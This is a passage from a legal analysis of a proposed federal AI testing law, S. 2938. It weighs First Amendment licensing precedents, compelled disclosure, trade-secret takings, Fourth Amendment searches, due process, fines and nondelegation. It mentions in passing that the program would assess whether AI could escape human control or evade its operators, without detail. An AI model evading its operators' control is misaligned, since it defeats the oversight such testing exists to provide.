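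Licensing a model is easier to defend than classifying a research paper, mainly because weights may not be speech and officials may be able to judge a model without judging its ideas. A paper is plainly speech, and officials classify it because of its content. If a court applied Stewart's test to S. 2938, the bar on release would fail because it does not depend on any finding of danger. An emergency order against one model is much closer to the injunction in *The Progressive*'s case, except that an official rather than a judge makes the finding of danger.

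Research is hardest to distinguish from products when a university publishes both at once. For example, academics might discover a cheap way to fine-tune an open-weight model to make it far better at planning laboratory experiments. They want to post a paper describing the method, along with the altered weights, but officials fear that people will use the model to make pathogens.

Mark and Scher would consider an order against publishing the paper a classic prior restraint, and a refusal to license the weights an administrative one. But other scientists need the weights to check the paper's claims. Mark and Scher read *Bernstein* as protecting software that its author used for academic communication, yet they want licensing to cover both academic and commercial models. By their reasoning, a court might have to treat the same kind of file as research when a university posts it and as a product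 when a company does.

Withholding the weights might also achieve very little. If the fine-tuning costs a few thousand dollars, anyone who reads the paper can repeat it, so officials would have to suppress the method too. They would then need to prove that a scientific paper would surely cause a disaster. The distinction between weights and research works much better for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Most people who read about the method could not afford to use it, so the government could control the weights and leave the research public.

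The academics would very probably defeat an order against publishing their paper. Their claim to publish the weights would depend on the kind of law involved. If S. 2938 covered them, a court might well accept a short delay for testing unrelated to their findings. If a licensing agency refused them permission because of what the model could explain to its users, they would have a stronger claim to protection under the Pentagon Papers case than almost any commercial developer.

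## What procedures a licensing scheme for speech must have

Most deployment conditions would delay models that nobody had found dangerous. Courts sometimes let officials require permission before speech, but they look closely at how long officials may take to decide, what they may consider, and who must go to court if officials refuse. The government could therefore have an excellent reason for checking models and still lose in court because the statute left out a deadline.

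### Film censorship in Maryland

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a theater in Baltimore, tested Maryland's film censorship law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the State Board of Censors. MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes the movie as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution of 1916. Maryland convicted Freedman, though it conceded that the board would have licensed the film.

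Maryland's film censorship board could reject films that it considered obscene or likely to corrupt morals or incite crime, and it had no deadline for deciding. An exhibitor who disagreed had to sue, and could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case that recorded the timing, the first court ruling took four months and final victory on appeal took six. The state's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case.

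The Supreme Court reversed Freedman's conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Four years earlier, in *Times Film Corp. v. Chicago*, it had held that a city may require exhibitors to submit films in advance, and it did not retreat from that. But it reasoned that people whose job is to censor will be less careful of free speech than a judge, and that an exhibitor may give up a single film rather than pay for a long lawsuit. A slow process can then make the censor's decision final. The Court therefore required that:

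- the censor, within a short fixed period, either issue the license or go to court to stop the showing
- any restraint before the court rules only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that lets the court do its work
- the court reach a final decision promptly
- the censor bear the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect the film.

The Court cited as a model a New York law on obscene books, which required a judge to hold a hearing within a day after the parties joined issue and to rule within two days after the hearing. It also noted that exhibitors schedule films well ahead, so a state could require them to submit a film early enough to finish any lawsuit before opening night. An AI statute could also require early submission, because labs plan their launches too. This would work less well for a lab that keeps changing its model until shortly before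 release.

### Permits that do not depend on content

In 1986 Dallas began requiring licenses for adult bookstores, cinemas and similar businesses. The police chief had 30 days to approve an application, but could not do so until the health, fire and building departments had inspected the premises, and those departments had no deadline. In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990), six Supreme Court justices agreed that the lack of a deadline made the scheme unconstitutional for businesses engaged in protected speech, because it let the city postpone a license indefinitely.

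The six disagreed about how much of *Freedman* applied. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and two colleagues required a deadline and prompt court review, but would have left the applicant to sue and prove its case. They reasoned that Dallas checked an applicant's general qualifications rather than the content of the books it sold, and that an owner whose whole business depends on a license has a strong incentive to challenge a denial. Justice Brennan and two others wanted all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. In their view, a license requirement that keeps someone from speaking does the same harm whatever the official's reason for refusing.

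The Court went further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for any park event of more than 50 people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana had received some permits and been refused others. The justices unanimously held that *Freedman* did not apply, because the requirement also covered soccer games and picnics and none of the 13 grounds for refusal concerned what anyone might say. The scheme still needed standards definite enough to guide officials and allow effective court review, and the Court held that Chicago's met this requirement. The park district had to decide within 28 days and give its reasons in writing.

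*City of Littleton v. Z. J. Gifts* (2004) concerned how quickly courts must review the denial of a license. Littleton, Colorado, took about 40 days to decide on a license for an adult bookstore, and a store that it turned down could appeal to a state court under the ordinary rules. The Supreme Court held that the store must get a prompt decision from the state court, rejecting the city's argument that prompt access to a court was enough. But it let Littleton rely on judges to speed up urgent cases, rather than set a timetable in the ordinance, because the grounds for refusal, such as unpaid taxes or a recent criminal conviction, were simple and objective.

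### Official discretion and suing without applying

Deadlines do little good if officials may refuse a license for any reason they like. Lakewood, Ohio, required an annual permit for newspaper racks on public property and gave the mayor almost complete freedom to refuse one. *The Plain Dealer*, a Cleveland newspaper, sued without completing an application. In *Lakewood*, the Supreme Court explained that a paper that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its coverage of him without anyone knowing. If he does refuse a permit, a judge has no standard for telling a grudge from a legitimate reason. The Court rejected the city's request to presume that the mayor would act in good faith, and said that limits on his discretion must appear in the law's text, in a binding interpretation or in well-established practice.

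This explains why people may sometimes challenge a licensing law without first applying for a license. Ordinarily, courts would reject a challenge from someone like Freedman, since he could have had a license if he had applied. But the law's existence can silence people who never apply, and requiring them to go through a defective process before challenging it would leave the defect in place. The argument works only against the scheme itself. In *Poulos v. New Hampshire* (1953), officials wrongly refused a Jehovah's Witness permission to hold a religious service in a park, and he held it anyway. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the licensing law was valid and he should have gone to court over the refusal.

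The law must also have a close enough connection to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with it. The *Lakewood* majority gave building permits as an example of a requirement that lacks this connection. It reasoned that a hostile official could refuse a permit to an unpopular newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but such chances are rare, so building codes are a poor tool for censorship, and the newspaper could sue afterward. Dallas made the same argument, saying that every business in the city needed a certificate of occupancy. O'Connor answered that adult businesses faced extra inspections, such as whenever they changed owners or renewed their licenses.

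### Where a model-testing law belongs

If a court decides that neither weights nor outputs are speech, a model-testing law works like an ordinary business licensing law, and none of these cases applies. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein treat such laws in Lawfare as aimed at capabilities, and would put most of them close to that category. At the other extreme, if weights are pure speech, as Paradis argues in Lawfare, the government decides whether someone may speak each time it rules on a release.

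S. 2938 somewhat resembles a building code because its compute threshold does not depend on what a model produces. But most models trained at that scale so far have been general-purpose systems that produce language, which people use for expression far more directly than they use buildings. If a court accepts that some releases are speech, the test under *Lakewood* is whether officials could use the process to punish or favor speakers, not whether the statute mentions speech. Officials probably could, because the product is so closely tied to language.

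An approval requirement whose tests measure functions, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, most resembles the Dallas and Littleton licenses. However, the Court's reasons for leniency in those cases don't apply well to AI models. Anyone can check whether a shop owner has paid taxes, but experts may disagree about whether a model can evade its operators' control. A bookstore's failure to get a license does not remove any particular book from the city, whereas a model that fails is unavailable everywhere. The Chicago permit helped groups share a limited space, but two models can launch on the same day without interfering with each other. A court could reasonably demand stricter procedures than the Supreme Court did in *Littleton*, even for a neutral test.

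O'Connor's point about incentives applies to only some developers. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to sue, though it may hesitate to antagonize officials who will also examine its next one. A university group that has modified an open-weight model is more like the film exhibitor in Freedman, with too little at stake in one release to pay for a long case.

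A test of whether a model explains how to make a weapon most resembles review by Maryland's film board, because officials would be judging what the model says. Under *Freedman*, the agency would have to approve the model by a deadline or go to court and justify stopping it. This requirement is hard to reconcile with approval schemes modeled on drug regulation, in which the company must prove its product safe. Mark and Scher list the government's burden of justifying a refusal among the safeguards a licensing scheme needs, yet they also want developers to demonstrate safety before releasing a model. A statute could require developers to submit evidence, but if the test is content-based, the agency would still have to persuade the judge.

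In the Chicago case, the Court required even a content-neutral licensing scheme to have adequate standards and effective court review. Mark and Scher therefore go too far when they cite the case to say that such a scheme does not need procedural safeguards.

### Auditing S. 2938

S. 2938 sets deadlines for creating the program and reporting to Congress, but none for testing a model. Even the Dallas ordinance gave the police chief 30 days to act on a license application.

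A federal court could supply the missing deadline. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law on importing obscene material by reading time limits into it: 14 days for the government to start a court case and 60 days to finish it. The justices had evidence that Congress wanted quick action. In *Blount v. Rizzi* (1971), they refused to rewrite a postal law whose detailed procedures left no room for such limits. S. 2938 has no detailed procedures that would conflict with a deadline, but it also has nothing to help a judge decide whether a test should take two weeks or a year.

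The bill gives no one express power to refuse a release, so it states no grounds for refusal. But a developer may deploy only if it is "in compliance," and the bill does not say who decides that or how. The one real limit is that the department may request only materials "necessary to carry out the program." The program's tasks include assessing whether AI could escape human control and preparing options for nationalization, so an official could connect almost any document in a lab to one of them. The bill also lists materials the department may request, but only as examples.

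Classified testing makes errors harder to challenge. The bill entitles developers to a report, but not to the test questions, the scoring or the reasons for further requests. In Chicago, officials had to explain a refusal in writing and, where feasible, suggest how the applicant could fix the problem. A developer whose employees lack security clearances might not learn what the department was waiting for.

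S. 2938's lack of a section on court review is a smaller defect. *Littleton* allows a legislature to rely on ordinary court review if the licensing criteria are neutral, and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenging federal agencies, lets people sue over final decisions and unreasonable delay. But under S. 2938 the department might never make a final decision about a release, in which case the developer could sue only over the delay. Judges often tolerate agency delays of many months, and when they do step in, they usually just order the agency to act, which would not necessarily allow the model's release.

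S. 2938 also leaves it to the developer to bring any pre-launch lawsuit. The government would have to prove its case only against a company that released its model without waiting and risked the daily fine.

### Whether a duty to participate is a license

The government's best defense is that S. 2938 creates no license that officials could refuse. Nobody can fail the tests, so officials make no decision that could conceal bias. The government can also cite *Times Film*, because *Freedman* did not reject the idea that the state may sometimes require people to submit material in advance.

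The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense of a permit requirement for door-to-door canvassers in *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002). The Ohio village required people to get a free permit before going door to door to promote a cause, and the mayor's office issued permits routinely. The Court struck down the requirement as it applied to religious and political canvassing. It objected to making citizens tell the government before they could speak to their neighbors, even if the village issued permits promptly and automatically. But it suggested that a rule limited to commercial activity and requests for money might have been valid. The case therefore helps a company selling access to a chatbot less than it helps a group publishing model weights for free to express a view.

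*FW/PBS* is more useful to developers because it shows that delay can be enough to make a licensing scheme unconstitutional. The Dallas inspectors did not judge books either, and the plaintiffs did not have to show that any inspector had turned them down. The scheme failed because a business could not open until officials finished inspections that they were free to postpone.

Whether S. 2938 works the same way depends on when the duty to participate ends. It could end once a developer has answered requests, end once testing is complete, or last as long as the program does. If it lasts as long as the program, the department could not sensibly require developers to finish participating before release. But a lapse after release could then put a developer out of compliance and make it unlawful to keep offering access to the model.

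Even if developers need not wait for test results, officials can delay a release by requesting material. The bill does not limit the number of requests, set a deadline for making them or give developers a grace period to answer. Read literally, it puts a developer that receives a new request the day before launch out of compliance until the developer delivers the material. An official might have a good reason for the request, such as an alarming result that needs explaining. But the official could also send more requests to a company that had criticized the administration, and without a standard for how much material is enough, the company would have trouble proving the motive, which is the danger the Court identified in *Lakewood*.

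A careful developer would probably ask the department for written confirmation that it was in compliance. The bill does not require the department to answer. If the department began sending such letters and companies stopped launching without them, the letters would in effect be licenses.

### A release held up by requests

Suppose Congress passes the text of S. 2938 in 2027, and a lab plans to publish a model's weights on March 1, 2028. The table's last column shows whether the lab could lawfully do so if participation means only enrolling and answering requests.

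| Date in 2028 | Event | Release allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | The lab enrolls and hands over the weights and code | Yes |
| February 22 | The department requests the training data | No |
| March 1 | The planned release date passes | No |
| March 20 | The lab delivers the data | Yes |
| April 3 | The department requests records of abandoned training runs | No |
| April 24 | The lab delivers the records | Yes |
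| June 1 | The department is still testing and has sent no report | Yes |

If participation lasts until testing ends, the answer is no on every date. The lab cannot be sure which reading a court will adopt. If it publishes on April 24 and later loses, it will owe at least $38 million for the days through the end of May. If it waits, it will be three months late on June 1, although no official has refused it anything. By then a competitor may have released a better model. In *Freedman*, the Court recognized that an exhibitor who won a long case might suffer a similar loss because the best time to show the film had passed.

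If publishing the weights counts as speech, the lab would have a strong procedural claim. The government would probably endorse the narrow reading in court, and a judge might accept it to avoid striking down the law. That would let the lab publish on June 1, but the department could still send another request on May 31. The judge would therefore also have to limit requests to some reasonable number or period, although the text sets no such limit. A judge unwilling to invent one could follow *FW/PBS* and bar enforcement of the deployment ban against developers engaged in protected speech, leaving it in force for everyone else.

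The department could avoid much of this trouble by adopting a binding rule before anyone sued. A limit of 30 days from the first handover would have expired on February 19, before the planned release. The rule would also have to list the materials developers must submit, because officials could otherwise restart the 30 days by calling a submission incomplete.

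## Objections to compulsory handover, disclosure and fines

Besides delaying releases, S. 2938 would make developers hand over confidential material on request or pay at least $1,000,000 a day. Developers could challenge these requirements even if a court held that model weights are not speech and that the bar on deployment is valid. They would likely argue that the government was forcing them to speak, taking their trade secrets, searching their files without a judge's approval, and punishing them without a fair hearing.

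### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that makes someone deliver a particular message, but businesses get less protection when the message concerns what they sell.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require a lawyer who advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees to disclose that they might still owe court costs. Under this rule, the government may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Many lower courts have since extended the rule to other purposes, such as health warnings. When a commercial disclosure requirement falls outside the rule, courts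 generally apply intermediate scrutiny.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the *Zauderer* rule harder for governments to use. California required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion is controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that companies can now resist even factual disclosures by calling the subject controversial. Courts have rejected mandatory cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A law requiring developers to publish warnings about their models' dangers could face the same objection.

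### Reporting to an agency

S. 2938 would make developers give information to an agency rather than to the public, which helps the government, as the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) shows. Oregon requires drugmakers to report the costs, profits and reasons behind large price increases. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. Two of the three judges upheld the reporting duty under intermediate scrutiny, treating the reports as commercial speech because they contained economic facts about particular products.

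The same two judges preferred a simpler rule, under which a report to the government gets strict scrutiny only if it forces a company to state a political or ideological opinion. They reasoned that a stricter rule would endanger routine filings, such as the annual returns that charities send to the tax authorities. But they did not adopt the simpler rule, because Oregon won under either rule.

The Ninth Circuit majority also had to distinguish two 2024 rulings in which the court had applied strict scrutiny to reporting laws. One California law made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harm. Another made social media companies tell the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The majority said those laws were different because they made companies take positions on disputed political questions. The dissenting judge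 thought that requiring companies to explain a price increase did the same.

The Supreme Court may yet review the Oregon case. The drug industry asked it to, and in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

A developer would have a weak compelled-speech claim against most of S. 2938. Handing over an existing file is much like answering a subpoena, and a company that produces a document in a lawsuit isn't understood to endorse it. The bill also covers "detailed information" about training and architecture, which a developer might have to write down for the first time, but that information would still be factual. In Washington, D.C., the government could cite *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which the federal appeals court there applied a standard close to rational-basis review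 to a rule requiring investment managers to report their holdings to a regulator.

The claim would be stronger if the department asked a developer to predict whether its model would erode civil liberties or harm labor markets. Opinions of this kind troubled the Ninth Circuit in 2024. S. 2938 leaves such judgments to the department, and officials would be wise to keep them out of any questionnaire.

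Reporting duties may also be harder to defend in California when they cover unreleased models. If the Ninth Circuit decides that every reporting duty gets strict scrutiny unless it concerns commercial speech, then to avoid that scrutiny the government would have to explain what is commercial about a model its developer uses only internally.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post high-level summaries of their training data. The summaries must include the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and has no exception for trade secrets.

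xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued three days before that. It claimed that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was unconstitutionally vague. In its request for a preliminary injunction it called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

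Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to root out certain kinds of bias, and cited a legislative analysis that mentioned bias. Bernal replied that the passage came from a supporter's testimony and that the statute required no information about bias.

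Bernal suggested that the summaries might be factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply the lenient *Zauderer* rule because the Supreme Court has used it only for misleading advertising. Under intermediate scrutiny, he thought it was too early to decide whether California had demanded more than it needed. That uncertainty hurt xAI, which had to show that it was likely to win. He criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail later, so his order is not a ruling that the law is valid.

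xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It wants strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters want something close to rational-basis review, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. At the argument on November 18, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

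If California wins, a compelled-speech challenge to S. 2938 will be even harder, since AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly. A win for xAI would not necessarily help much against a federal testing law. Hattingh (2026) suggests in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's needs with less damage to trade secrets. A court that struck down AB 2013 could point to such disclosure as the better alternative.

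### When disclosure takes a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protects trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confidential data to register its pesticides, and objected when the agency proposed to disclose some of it. The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data:

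- Before 1972 the statute did not mention confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and disclosure was not a taking.
- From 1972 to 1978 the statute promised to protect trade secrets, so disclosure could be a taking.
- After the 1978 amendments the statute openly allowed the EPA to disclose health, safety and environmental data, so a company that applied anyway had accepted the terms.

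The government can therefore make disclosure a condition of selling a product. The Supreme Court observed that a company that valued its secrets more than American sales could sell its pesticide only abroad. The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to drugs in *Stolfi*, since a manufacturer unwilling to risk publication could stop selling in Oregon.

The Constitution limits what the government can demand in return for letting someone sell a product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), officials had demanded 47 percent of a grower's raisins in return for letting him sell the rest. The Supreme Court held that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, blocked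 a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette makers' ingredient lists public, even though tobacco is dangerous and heavily regulated.

The government would argue that an AI model capable of helping someone make a weapon is more like a pesticide than a raisin. The comparison is fair for the most capable models, but the Ninth Circuit stressed how long governments had regulated drugs, and they have regulated AI only briefly. Hattingh responds to a similar point in xAI's case, arguing that no company entering such a new industry could reasonably assume it would stay unregulated.

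The better reply for developers is that S. 2938 does not offer them a voluntary exchange. Monsanto could keep its data secret by not registering a pesticide, but a developer would generally have to hand over the weights even if it kept its model off the market. A company that finished training before the bill passed would have even less choice.

### Weights on government servers

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill, has no confidentiality clause. This makes handover riskier for developers and also weakens their property claims, because *Monsanto* gives owners much less protection when a statute is silent on confidentiality than when the government breaks a promise of it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but the Court held in *Monsanto* that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality to companies that submit data.

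The government is unlikely to commit a taking if it only holds a copy of the weights for testing. The developer can keep using and selling its model, and the weights remain a trade secret if officials protect them. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court was generally strict about government-authorized access to property, but it said the government may usually require reasonable safety inspections as a condition of a permit.

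The developer's takings claim would be much stronger if the department let other agencies use the model for their own work, since the government would then be getting for free something it would normally buy. S. 2938 does not expressly forbid such use. Publishing the weights would destroy the trade secret. A foreign intelligence service that stole the department's copy could do as much damage, but courts seldom treat officials' carelessness as a taking, so the developer might recover nothing.

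If a lab already plans to publish its model's weights, they won't stay secret, though its data and training methods may include valuable secrets.

Even a successful property claim would probably not stop federal testing. In *Monsanto*, the Court held that an owner generally cannot get an injunction against an authorized taking if it can sue the federal government for compensation afterward. A company that had spent $500 million on a model would find compensation a poor substitute for secrecy.

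### Demands for files as searches

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business records as well as homes. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment.

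The Court did not require a warrant for every inspection. The police could instead use an administrative subpoena, a written demand that an official issues without a judge's approval. The owner could then ask a judge to cancel it, and officials could not punish the owner for refusing in the meantime.

S. 2938 has much the same defect as the ordinance. The department may request the weights, and the bill provides no way to contest a request before the daily fine begins. A developer that waited 60 days for a judge to decide whether its training data was "necessary" to the program could owe at least $60 million. The material is also far more revealing than a hotel register. Training data may include customers' conversations, and anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the company's main product.

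The government could reply that S. 2938 creates a reporting duty, not a search. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that banks report certain large currency transactions. But a form about particular transactions is much narrower than an open-ended demand for a company's files. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to hand over records on all their local hosts every month, finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment.

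The government would also invoke the exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners have little reason to expect privacy from inspectors. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognized only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running an automobile junkyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing about running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. That reasoning is harder to apply to AI models that can attack computer networks.

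AI has no long history of federal inspection, but that may not be decisive. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which concerned mines, the Court said that warrantless inspections of a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, can be lawful without decades of prior regulation. But nuclear operators already worked under a detailed federal licensing system, while S. 2938 would be close to the first binding federal rule for AI developers. A single statute can hardly create both a warrantless inspection and the history of close regulation needed to justify it.

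Even in a closely regulated industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit officials' discretion as a warrant would. The requests in S. 2938 are open-ended, so they would fail the requirement to limit discretion. The government would also struggle to show that it needs surprise. A hotel owner might alter a guest register while officials wait for a judge, but a developer could not easily replace a trained model with a convincing substitute, especially if the law required it to preserve the original.

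A developer would probably win this argument against the bill as written. A judge might then bar the department from collecting fines for the period before a court had reviewed a disputed request, but leave the rest of the program in place. Congress could fix the problem by letting developers challenge requests in court and pausing the fine until the judge ruled.

### What hearing a developer can demand

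The government may not deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. To invoke this protection, a developer must first show that it has a liberty or property interest at stake. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a person has a property interest in a benefit only if they have a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, not just a hope of receiving it. A developer would have little claim to approval if an AI licensing law let officials refuse any model they considered unsafe, but it would be entitled to a license if the law required officials to approve every model that met listed conditions and its model met them.

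Developers have a good due process argument under S. 2938, because a developer that has complied with its duties may deploy without anyone's permission. If the department declared a developer out of compliance, the developer could demand an explanation and a chance to contest the finding. If publishing the model is speech, the developer also has a protected liberty regardless of what the statute provides.

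The government would cite recent cases about Medicare drug prices. In one, the Third Circuit rejected AstraZeneca's due process claim because a manufacturer has no property right to sell at a particular price. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that case and five others, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Turns Away First Wave of Negotiation Program Challenges* (2026). But Medicare is a buyer deciding what it will pay, while S. 2938 would stop a developer from offering its model to anyone.

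Classified tests would limit what a hearing could accomplish. The closest precedent is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). A Chinese-owned company had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and the president, citing national security, ordered it to sell them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence.

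An AI developer could expect about the same treatment. It could learn that its model had failed a test of cyberattack ability and see any unclassified results, but it probably could not see the test questions. It also could not insist on security clearances for its engineers, because courts leave clearance decisions almost entirely to the executive branch.

A secret rule differs from secret evidence in an important way. Ralls knew what officials wanted it to do, but a developer might not know how to comply if the passing score or the list of forbidden abilities were itself classified. Courts do not let an agency punish people for breaking a rule they had no fair way to discover. As a workable compromise, the government could publish the standard and keep the individual test questions secret.

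### Who may impose the fine

The Securities and Exchange Commission tried George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, for fraud before one of its own administrative judges and ordered him and his firm to pay $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a jury in federal court. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in suits of the kind that common-law courts heard in the 18th century, and the Court reasoned that this suit qualified because the penalty was meant to punish and deter and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

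Failing to join an AI testing program has no obvious common-law equivalent. If Congress let the Department of Energy impose the fine itself, the government would rely on *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), in which the Court allowed an agency to fine employers without a jury under new workplace safety rules. The *Jarkesy* majority read that case narrowly but did not overrule it. Developers would answer that a fine of $1,000,000 a day is plainly a punishment, whatever the offense is called.

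S. 2938 may unintentionally avoid this dispute. It provides that a violator "shall be fined" but does not specify who imposes the fine. When a statute creates a civil penalty without specifying how to collect it, another federal law lets the government sue for it in court. The developer could then have a jury decide whether it broke the law, although under *Tull v. United States* (1987) the judge could set the amount.

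The wording also resembles that of many criminal statutes. If a court read it as criminal, prosecutors would have to prove the violation beyond a reasonable doubt. Under *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), which concerned a fine of up to $50,000 for each day of illegally storing mercury, a jury would also have to find how many days the violation lasted.

The size of the fine raises a separate problem under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that it would be grossly disproportionate to take all of the $357,144 in cash that a traveler had tried to carry out of the country without reporting it. The money was lawful, and his failure to report it had deprived the government only of information.

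A small research group that modified a large open-weight model and delivered its training records a week late would owe at least $7 million. Under the bill, a judge could not reduce the fine for an honest mistake. The group would have a good case against the fine, unlike a large developer that knowingly concealed a dangerous model for a week.

### Which objections matter most

The search objection threatens the largest part of S. 2938, because it applies to every developer and every request, whether or not weights are speech. It also affects the bar on deployment, which applies to developers who don't meet those requests. Without the handover duty, the department could still test models through an interface the developer controlled, but it would see much less.

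The compelled speech objection ranks second. It would probably defeat only questions that ask for opinions, but adding a hearing or a subpoena procedure would not make those questions constitutional. Due process comes next, because it could delay or reverse a decision against one developer without ending the program. The objections to the fine would affect who may impose it or how large it may be, but not the duty to take part in testing. The property claim ranks last because a developer that won would still have to submit its model, though the government might owe it a great deal of money.

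## Whether Congress may leave the testing standards to an agency or private evaluators

A developer can also object to who writes the rules, whether or not model weights are speech. Members of Congress cannot design a test of whether a model would help someone make nerve gas, so any realistic bill leaves that work to officials or outside experts. The nondelegation doctrine limits how much Congress may leave to them. Article I of the Constitution gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress, and courts infer that Congress may not hand those powers to anyone else.

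### The intelligible principle test

In 1922 Congress let the president raise or lower a tariff by up to half, to equalize the cost of producing goods at home and abroad. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928) because Congress had chosen the goal, which gave the president an "intelligible principle" to follow and left him only to work out the costs.

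The Court has found such a principle missing in only two cases, both decided in 1935 and involving the same New Deal statute. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas, without indicating when he should do so. *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* involved a much broader power to approve "codes of fair competition" for almost any trade. The trade's own associations often drafted these codes, and breaking one was a crime. The statute gave the president little guidance beyond general aims, such as rehabilitating industry.

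The Court later upheld laws that told agencies to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest" and to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health." The opinions in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) suggested that the Court might become stricter. Congress had let the attorney general decide how a new sex-offender registration law would apply to people convicted before it passed. The Court upheld the law 5–3, but only by reading it to require their registration as soon as feasible. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, argued in dissent that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and may leave only details and fact-finding to officials. Justice Alito voted to uphold the law but was willing to reconsider the test, and Justice Kavanaugh, who had not taken part, later showed interest in Gorsuch's view.

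### What the Court decided in 2025

The Supreme Court did not make the expected change in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, people with low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress made telecommunications carriers pay for the fund but set no rate or cap. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected costs by the carriers' projected revenue, and each carrier pays that share of its own projected revenue. The share for early 2022 was 25.2 percent. A private nonprofit company, owned by an association of carriers, prepares the projections.

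Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, argued that Congress had given away its taxing power to the FCC, which had then passed it to the company. The Fifth Circuit held that the two steps together were unconstitutional, without deciding whether either was invalid by itself. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, with Roberts and Kavanaugh in the majority.

Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The standards in the statute must also let courts and the public tell whether the agency has followed the law. A power that affects the whole economy requires more guidance from Congress than a narrow technical one.

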